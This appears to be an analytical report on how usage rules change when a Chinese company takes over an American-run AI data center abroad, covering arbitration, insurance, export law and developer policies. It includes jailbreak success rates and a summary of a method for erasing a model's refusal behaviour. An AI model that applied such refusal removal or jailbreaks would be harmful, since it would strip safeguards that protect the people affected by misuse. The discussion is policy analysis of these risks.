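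The main forum for such cases is the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank. Its member states must enforce the monetary part of an award as if it were a final judgment of their own courts, but this duty doesn't cover an order to return a data center. Of the main host countries, only India is outside ICSID. Investors usually enforce awards from other tribunals under the New York Convention, which has more than 170 member states but allows courts to refuse enforcement on some grounds.

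Quinn Emanuel cites an ICSID study, which found that states voluntarily paid or settled about 90% of the damages awards whose outcome is known. Some states have much worse records than average. Spain's unpaid awards rose from eight to fifteen in one year, leaving at least $1.3 billion outstanding.

When a state refuses to pay, the company has to find property abroad to seize that the state uses for business, because embassies and most other official property are protected. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have very large investments in Western countries, so they would have more to lose than Djibouti. But their sovereign wealth funds are often separate legal entities, and a court might not let the company seize a fund's assets for the government's debt.

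Many cases end in a settlement for much less than the claim. Vattenfall, a Swedish energy company, claimed €4.3 billion from Germany over its nuclear phase-out and settled for €1.425 billion in 2021, about nine years after filing the case. gCaptain's *CK Hutchison Seeks $1.5 Billion for Loss of Panama Assets* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes an Egyptian case in which the port authority in Damietta canceled a container terminal concession in 2015. A tribunal awarded damages in 2020, but Egypt's top court rejected that decision, and the investors eventually accepted a partial payment.

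Compensation can still affect the host's decision. In the invented example of a host's choice, a country that valued new American chips at only $1 billion gained $400 million by switching. If it also had a 50% chance of paying $1 billion in compensation, the expected cost of $500 million would erase that gain. But if the payment came five years later and the host discounted future costs by 8% a year, the expected cost would fall to about $340 million, and switching would leave the host about $60 million ahead.

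Delay also helps the new operator. Five years of arbitration would last about as long as the commercial life of the chips, so the Chinese operator could use them throughout their best years. Even a full award would compensate the American shareholders but do little to address Washington's concern about who controls the computing power.

### Would insurance pay?

Political-risk insurance could compensate the company sooner. These policies typically cover expropriation, political violence and restrictions on moving money out of the country, and some cover a government's refusal to pay an arbitration award. The insurer normally waits several months to see whether the company has lost its property. After paying, it takes over the company's claim against the host state.

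The US government's development bank, the DFC, sells this insurance, as do the World Bank's insurance arm, MIGA, and private insurers. A government-backed insurer can discourage a seizure because the host would face a dispute with Washington or the World Bank as well as the company. But the DFC and MIGA have focused on poorer countries, so a company in the Gulf would probably rely more on private insurers. The largest campuses cost tens of billions of dollars, which is probably more than insurers would cover at a single site.

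Insurers may also dispute what happened. The companies that leased planes to Russian airlines had to sue their insurers, and an English court ruled in the companies' favor only in June 2025, more than three years after they lost the planes. A data center's owner could face similar arguments if its chips were still running in the same building and the government called the new arrangement temporary.

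### When would the American company have no claim?

All these remedies require the host to have broken a promise or a legal duty, and a change of operator doesn't always involve that.

| How the American company leaves | Its likely claim against the host |
|---|---|
| The government seizes the site during the contract | Strong, if a treaty or contract covers it |
| The government cancels permits or forces a sale | Possible, depending on its reasons and earlier promises |
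| A local court annuls the contract | Disputed, as in Panama |
| The contract ends and the host doesn't renew it | Usually none, unless the company had a right to renew |
| The company sells the site voluntarily | Usually none |
| The company leaves because Washington orders it to | Usually none, and the host may have a claim against the company |

Declining to renew a lease or contract is the easiest of these options for a host that can wait. Google's landlord at Elmina, for example, could choose another tenant when the lease ends without expropriating anything. A service contract with a ministry might last only a few years. The host would still have to comply with American export law, but it wouldn't owe the old operator compensation just for choosing a new one.

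When it negotiates the original contract, the American company can protect itself by asking for a right to renew, a veto over its successor, or a right to remove the chips when the contract ends. The right to remove the chips would be the most useful against a Chinese operator, but only if the American company owns them.

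## What would a Chinese operator change in the rules on use?

A Chinese operator would replace the American cloud company's terms of service with its own. It would also probably lose access to the closed American models, along with the rules their developers enforce. These company rules are the main limits on surveillance and weapons projects, because export law mostly controls who uses the chips, and host governments tend to exempt their security services from their own laws.

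### The rules at an American-run site

| Source of the rule | What it mainly limits | Who enforces it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export law and license conditions | Who may use the chips | BIS | Fines, prosecution, no more chips |
| Cloud company's terms | What customers do with its services | The American operator | Closing the account |
| Model developer's policy | What people use the model for | The developer | Monitoring, blocked answers, suspension |
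| Host law | Whatever the host chooses | Local police, regulators and courts | Local penalties |

American export law has few rules on what a friendly government does with its chips. It restricts work on weapons of mass destruction almost everywhere. Its broader military restrictions apply to a short list of countries that includes China and Russia but not Egypt or the UAE. Since 2020, BIS has considered human rights when it reviews most license applications, and it can attach conditions to the licenses, but it can do neither in the UAE if nobody there has to apply for one.

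Customer checks are stricter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule requires data centers to do "robust due diligence on their customers", including checks for direct or indirect Chinese ownership. For sales of H200-class chips to China itself, the bureau has also required sellers since January 2026 to list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

Some lawyers advise data center companies to check what customers do with the computers as well as who the customers are. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* recommends that even a company that only houses other people's servers get customers to certify that they won't develop AI for the military or for surveillance. It also suggests audits, repeated certifications and a right to end the contract. These steps are meant to avoid trouble with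 Washington, so a Chinese operator that had already defied Washington would have little reason to take them.

Microsoft's terms are more specific. They include a general ban on tracking people without consent, and they prohibit police anywhere from using its AI services to identify people in public with live facial recognition on mobile cameras. But a customer can also rent machines without those services and install its own software, and Microsoft may not know what that software does.

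In May 2025, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken its terms, though it admitted that it couldn't see everything customers did. That August, The Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that an intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated again and cut off some of the unit's services in September. By then, the unit had reportedly moved the data elsewhere. So an American operator will sometimes enforce its terms against a government, but Microsoft did so only after journalists had found the problem.

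### What a model developer forbids

Developers of closed models can see more of how their models are used because requests pass through systems that the developers or their cloud partners control. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who uses its models, including through a cloud company. It prohibits tracking people without their consent and gives "facial recognition, battlefield management, predictive policing" as examples. It also bars using the models to suggest whom to investigate or arrest, or to identify content for a government to censor. The weapons section covers software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement".

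Anthropic watches for violations and can warn a user or slow, limit or end their access. It also applies the policy to AI agents, which carry out tasks with other software. Anthropic's *Using agents according to our Usage Policy* bars agents from using facial recognition software or websites, so a ministry can't get around the ban by having Claude operate somebody else's system.

Governments can negotiate exceptions. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, as it stood in September 2025, allowed carefully selected government bodies to use its models for lawful foreign intelligence analysis. The bans on weapons, censorship and domestic surveillance still applied to those bodies.

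Anthropic also refuses some customers because of who owns them. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* bars any organization controlled through ownership by a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its products, such as China. This includes any company more than 50% owned by companies headquartered in such a country, wherever it operates. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) confirms that the restriction covers Chinese firms' overseas businesses.

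Under the ownership test, a Chinese company that bought the Abu Dhabi site could not offer Claude there. The test might not apply to an Egyptian state company that hired Huawei as a contractor, since Huawei would own no part of the company, but Anthropic would presumably withdraw its models anyway.

The US government can add its own rules on use, as it did in June when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. Mayer Brown (2026) calls such a worldwide license requirement "without precedent" and notes that a customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn it.

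### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

The US government has itself fought one of these policies. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept a similar clause, but it refused.

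In March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the Pentagon ordered the company's products removed within 180 days. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. An appeals court in Washington upheld the other on September 25 by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

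Both sides have a serious argument. Anthropic thinks AI isn't reliable enough to control weapons on its own and that mass domestic surveillance violates basic rights. Hegseth argues that a supplier's restrictions could make a model stop working during a military operation, which the majority called a "deeply sobering prospect". A host government could make Hegseth's argument about an American cloud company with more reason, since the supplier would be foreign.

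The dispute makes it harder for Washington to tell other governments to accept limits it rejects for itself. An "any lawful use" clause would also do little to limit some host governments. Egypt's data protection law doesn't cover data held by national security bodies, which it defines to include the interior ministry. The UAE's law exempts government bodies that process personal data, and Malaysia's exempts the federal and state governments. If an American company accepted the Pentagon's clause in Egypt, the government would largely decide what the company had to allow.

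### What would bind the Chinese company?

China regulates AI heavily, but most of its rules would not apply to a Chinese company operating in the Gulf. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the state. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. A 2024 technical standard adds a test in which a model must refuse at least 95% of questions on forbidden subjects. These measures would not cover a Chinese company that served only Egyptian ministries from a site in Egypt.

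China's rules on facial recognition are also stricter than many people expect. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, cameras that identify people in public places must be necessary for public security and have clear signs. Further rules on facial recognition took effect in June 2025. The United States has no comparable general federal statute, and the American company Clearview AI sells face searches to police. But the Chinese rules give the police wide discretion. They also mostly cover data processed inside China or about people there, so an Egyptian ministry tracking its own citizens in Cairo would break neither country's rules on facial recognition.

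China's Cybersecurity Law requires many online services to verify customers' real identities, but it covers networks in mainland China. A Chinese operator abroad would check customers as its contracts and the host country's law required.

The Chinese laws most likely to apply abroad give the state more access rather than restricting customers. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organizations to support intelligence work and allows intelligence agencies to operate outside the country. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organizations to cooperate when security agencies collect data for national security. The Chinese government says it doesn't ask companies to break other countries' laws by handing over data stored there, and Huawei says it would refuse such a request. Lawyers disagree about how far the duty to cooperate extends. A host would still take a risk, because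 a company that does most of its business in China would find it very hard to refuse.

Another set of Chinese laws could weaken the American rules that remain. Rules from 2021 let China's commerce ministry forbid companies to comply with foreign laws that it considers an unjustified interference with Chinese business in third countries. If BIS ordered the new operator in Abu Dhabi to turn away Chinese customers, the operator might face penalties in China for obeying.

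Alibaba Cloud's and Huawei Cloud's international terms of service prohibit illegal activity, attacks on networks and various kinds of harmful content, much as American providers' terms do. Neither company is known to have a specific public ban on governments using facial recognition to track people. The general ban on illegal activity wouldn't stop an interior ministry from doing so where local law allows it.

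Both companies have responded to public criticism of their facial recognition software. In 2020 the research group IPVM found that Alibaba Cloud offered software that could pick out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, and that Huawei had tested a similar system. Alibaba said customers had never used the feature and that it had removed ethnic tags from its products. Huawei said its system was only a test. Bad publicity can therefore have some effect on a Chinese operator, though a secret contract with a ministry would probably attract less of it.

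### Open-weight licenses and the missing developer

The developer of an open-weight model can limit its use only through the license that comes with the download. DeepSeek's license for the original V3 model, from December 2024, prohibited military use "in any way". DeepSeek released R1 a month later under the MIT license, which has no such limits. Alibaba published many of its Qwen3 models under the Apache license, which doesn't restrict uses either. Among American developers, Meta prohibits military use of its Llama models with some exceptions, while OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 under the Apache license.

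Even a strict license is hard to enforce. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Llama model for military use. Meta said this violated its policy, but it could not switch off the copy. That month Meta also announced that American defense agencies and contractors could use Llama, an exception to its ban on military use.

American operators therefore already run open-weight models without the developer monitoring their use. If a ministry used a DeepSeek model through Amazon's Bedrock service, Amazon would apply its own terms and automated checks for abuse. Those protections would be weaker if the ministry rented servers and installed the model itself. Switching from DeepSeek's model to gpt-oss wouldn't add monitoring by the developer, because OpenAI can't see what people do with downloaded copies.

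If a Chinese company took over this site, the ministry would no longer be bound by Amazon's terms. The handover wouldn't free it from any developer's policy, because nobody was enforcing one. The change would be much larger at a site where customers use Claude or another closed model. Knowing which models a site's customers use before a handover would therefore help a lot in predicting how the rules on use would change.

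### Do Chinese models refuse less?

Developers can also limit a model's use by training it to refuse some requests. This tendency to refuse is part of the weights, so every copy of the model has it.

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, found that DeepSeek's models were easier to misuse than the leading American ones. Under a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models on its own servers, as a host country might. The US government wants to promote American AI, which may have biased the tests, but bias would not easily explain so large a gap.

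An earlier test suggests that nationality isn't the whole explanation. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used an automated jailbreak to send DeepSeek's R1 50 harmful requests, and it refused none of them.

| Model | Developer's country | Open-weight? | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | China | Yes | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | Yes | 96% |
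| GPT-4o | United States | No | 86% |
| o1-preview | United States | No | 26% |

Llama did almost as badly as R1, and the two closed models from OpenAI had very different results. Differences between developers, and between a company's older and newer models, can be as large as those between countries. All of these models are now old, so the figures are better evidence of this variation than of how the newest Chinese models behave.

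Chinese models are stricter on political subjects that matter to Beijing. R1 often refused questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre or repeated the official position, even when people ran it outside China. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did. An Egyptian civil servant using such a model might therefore find it easier to get help with malware than an accurate answer about Taiwan.

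Whoever holds the weights can remove both kinds of refusal. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer politically sensitive questions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) describes a method that takes less computing than retraining. It compares a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, finds a pattern that marks the harmful ones, and erases it. After this change, 13 open-weight models, some American and some Chinese, stopped refusing most harmful requests but kept nearly all their other abilities.

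Refusals therefore stop ordinary users more effectively than they stop an operator with competent engineers. The claim that a Chinese operator would bring looser rules is fairly well supported for hacking and other crimes, provided the operator ran models like R1 without extra safeguards. The claim is wrong for political content about China unless the operator retrains the model. Refusals may hardly matter for surveillance by the host government, because most of that work doesn't need a chatbot.

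### Tracking protesters by face

Suppose Egypt's interior ministry wants to use street cameras to identify people at protests and track them across the city. Software finds each face in the video and turns it into a list of numbers, often 512. It then compares that list with lists made from photographs of known people, such as those in a national identity database.

The comparison takes little computing power. Searching a database of 100 million people takes about 102 billion operations, or 512 multiplications and 512 additions per person. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second, in theory enough for nearly 10,000 searches. At two bytes per number, the database would take up about 102 gigabytes, slightly more than one H100 can hold, so the ministry would need two chips. Even at a twentieth of their theoretical speed, two chips could check about 80 million faces a day. Finding the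 faces in live video takes more computation, but the whole system would still need only a tiny part of a large AI data center.

At an American-run site, the four layers of rules would work roughly like this:

1. **Host law** would allow the project or exempt the ministry from data protection rules.
2. **Export law** would probably allow it as well, unless the license for the chips had a human rights condition. The ministry isn't Chinese, and the work isn't a forbidden weapons program.
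3. **The cloud company** would refuse to provide its own face-matching service for the purpose. If the ministry installed its own software on rented machines, the company might find out only from journalists or an employee.
4. **The model developer** would forbid the ministry to use a closed model such as Claude to build the system, compile files on protesters or suggest arrests. The developer would have no say over free face-matching software.

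If a Chinese company took over, the first layer, export law, would stay the same. American officials might object to the takeover itself, but export law would still have little to do with the protesters. The third layer would change most. The new operator's terms would probably permit work that local law allows, and its engineers might help install the system. In the fourth layer, Claude would no longer be available, and the ministry could use an open-weight model to summarize the files.

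The Chinese company Huawei has supplied this kind of system to police in Uganda. After protests in November 2020, the police said that Huawei's camera network, which includes facial recognition, had helped them find some of the 836 people they arrested. Huawei sold the police a complete system, so it did not replace an American operator.

The same is true of Egypt, which wanted its new data centers partly for surveillance. The commentary *US-China AI Rivalry Escalates in Egypt* (2026) reports that the Chinese offer includes iFlytek, a Chinese AI company under American sanctions, and technology for identifying people and vehicles from the national population database. These details would make the offer similar to the example, but a commentary is weak evidence for them.

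A government that only wants to match faces therefore doesn't need to hand over a large data center, because it could put a few servers in a police building. Replacing the operator would matter more for surveillance that needs a lot of computing power, such as using a language model to scan millions of private messages every day and flag critics of the government. An American operator might notice a customer using thousands of chips this way, and a Chinese operator would have less reason to object.

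### Military targeting

Suppose the host's army wants software to pick out targets in drone video and recommend which to strike first. Host law would again allow it. Anthropic's public policy prohibits this work for any country's army. Cloud companies are less consistent. In February 2025 Google dropped a promise not to use AI for weapons, and other American companies have large defense businesses.

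America's International Traffic in Arms Regulations matter more here than in the surveillance case, because they generally require Americans to get State Department approval before helping a foreign military develop or use weapons. If Microsoft's engineers helped the army connect its software to a weapon, they would probably need permission. Renting out ordinary computers might not count as such help. The regulations apply to the people providing the help, so a Chinese company with no American staff would mostly escape them.

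China's Export Control Law of 2020 also requires approval for military exports, so the new operator would need Beijing's permission instead of Washington's to give an army some kinds of help. Beijing might refuse if the army's likely opponent were a friend of China. For a Gulf army worried about Iran, which has close ties to China, such a refusal could be a bigger problem than Anthropic's policy.

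The army would probably keep its most sensitive targeting work off a shared commercial site anyway. It could run a small open-weight model on its own computers, where neither an American nor a Chinese operator could see the targets.

### Which rules survive each change?

The table covers the four changes people tend to confuse. "On paper" means that a rule still applies, but whoever usually enforces it may have no practical way to do so.

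| Rule | New Chinese tenant | Chinese model on unchanged machines | Change of operator | State takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the host can change it |
| General export rules on the chips | Yes | Yes | On paper | On paper |
| Conditions in a site's export license | Yes | Yes | On paper, if they still bind anyone there | On paper, if they still bind anyone there |
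| American cloud company's terms | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Closed-model developer's policy | Yes, for its own models | Yes, for its own models | No, once the developer withdraws | No, once the developer withdraws |
| Open-weight model's license | On paper | On paper | On paper | On paper |
| Limits on Americans' help to foreign armies | Yes | Yes | Only for Americans still involved | Only for Americans still involved |

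The first two changes leave nearly all the rules in place, although they let in a customer or a model that some of those rules don't cover. The other two remove the same company rules whether or not a Chinese company is involved. A Gulf government that ran the site itself could let its interior ministry use it the next day, though Chinese laws on intelligence and data would not apply to the operator. For the protesters, a takeover by the state could be as bad as one by a Chinese operator.

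If the new operator had a stolen or abandoned copy of a closed model, the developer's policy would still exist, but the developer would receive no reports and couldn't close anyone's account. The operator could also retrain the copy to stop refusing requests.

### Could the threat of switching be enough?

A host government might get looser rules without changing operators. If it can credibly threaten to hire Huawei, an American company might give it a private exemption. Both sides would lose less this way than in a handover, because the host would keep its American chips and the company would keep its customer.

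The best-documented concession of this kind involved competition among American companies. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. The Guardian and its Israeli partners reported in October 2025 that the contract forbids the companies from restricting how Israeli agencies use the services, even if a use breaks their ordinary terms. Microsoft had also bid, and sources told the newspaper that it had hurt its chances by refusing some Israeli demands. Google and Amazon denied helping Israel evade their legal obligations. If the report is right, a government got American cloud companies to give up the important power to restrict how it uses their services, without needing a Chinese rival.

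Egypt is the clearest case with a Chinese rival, since Huawei's bid there prompted a competing American offer. It shows less about the rules on use, because no publicly known terms indicate whether the American companies agreed to military or surveillance work.

Companies have also relaxed their public policies for other reasons. OpenAI removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 but kept a ban on developing weapons. When Google dropped its weapons promise a year later, its executives cited global competition in AI and argued that democracies should lead it. They were presumably thinking of China, but they were not responding to a particular country's threat to switch.

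Anthropic, by contrast, refused the Pentagon's terms even though it says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars, and few host countries could threaten it with a bigger loss. Its public rules on surveillance have also grown broader. An older version barred businesses from using its models for covert tracking and facial recognition, whereas the current ban applies to every user and covers tracking whether or not it is covert.

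Under its current policy, Anthropic may tailor the restrictions for "certain governmental customers" if it thinks the contract and safeguards are adequate. A host that invests in the company, or buys a lot of computing time, might hope to influence that judgment. In a 2025 memo that WIRED published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that Gulf investors could gain some soft power over the company through the promise of future money, but that he still wanted to seek their investment.

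American companies also have reasons to resist. News of an exemption for one interior ministry could leak, as the details of Project Nimbus did, and anger employees and customers elsewhere. The companies can also guess that a host that still needs new Nvidia chips won't leave. A small country that wants only a few thousand chips can threaten to leave more credibly, but it offers less business, so an American company could let Huawei have the contract.
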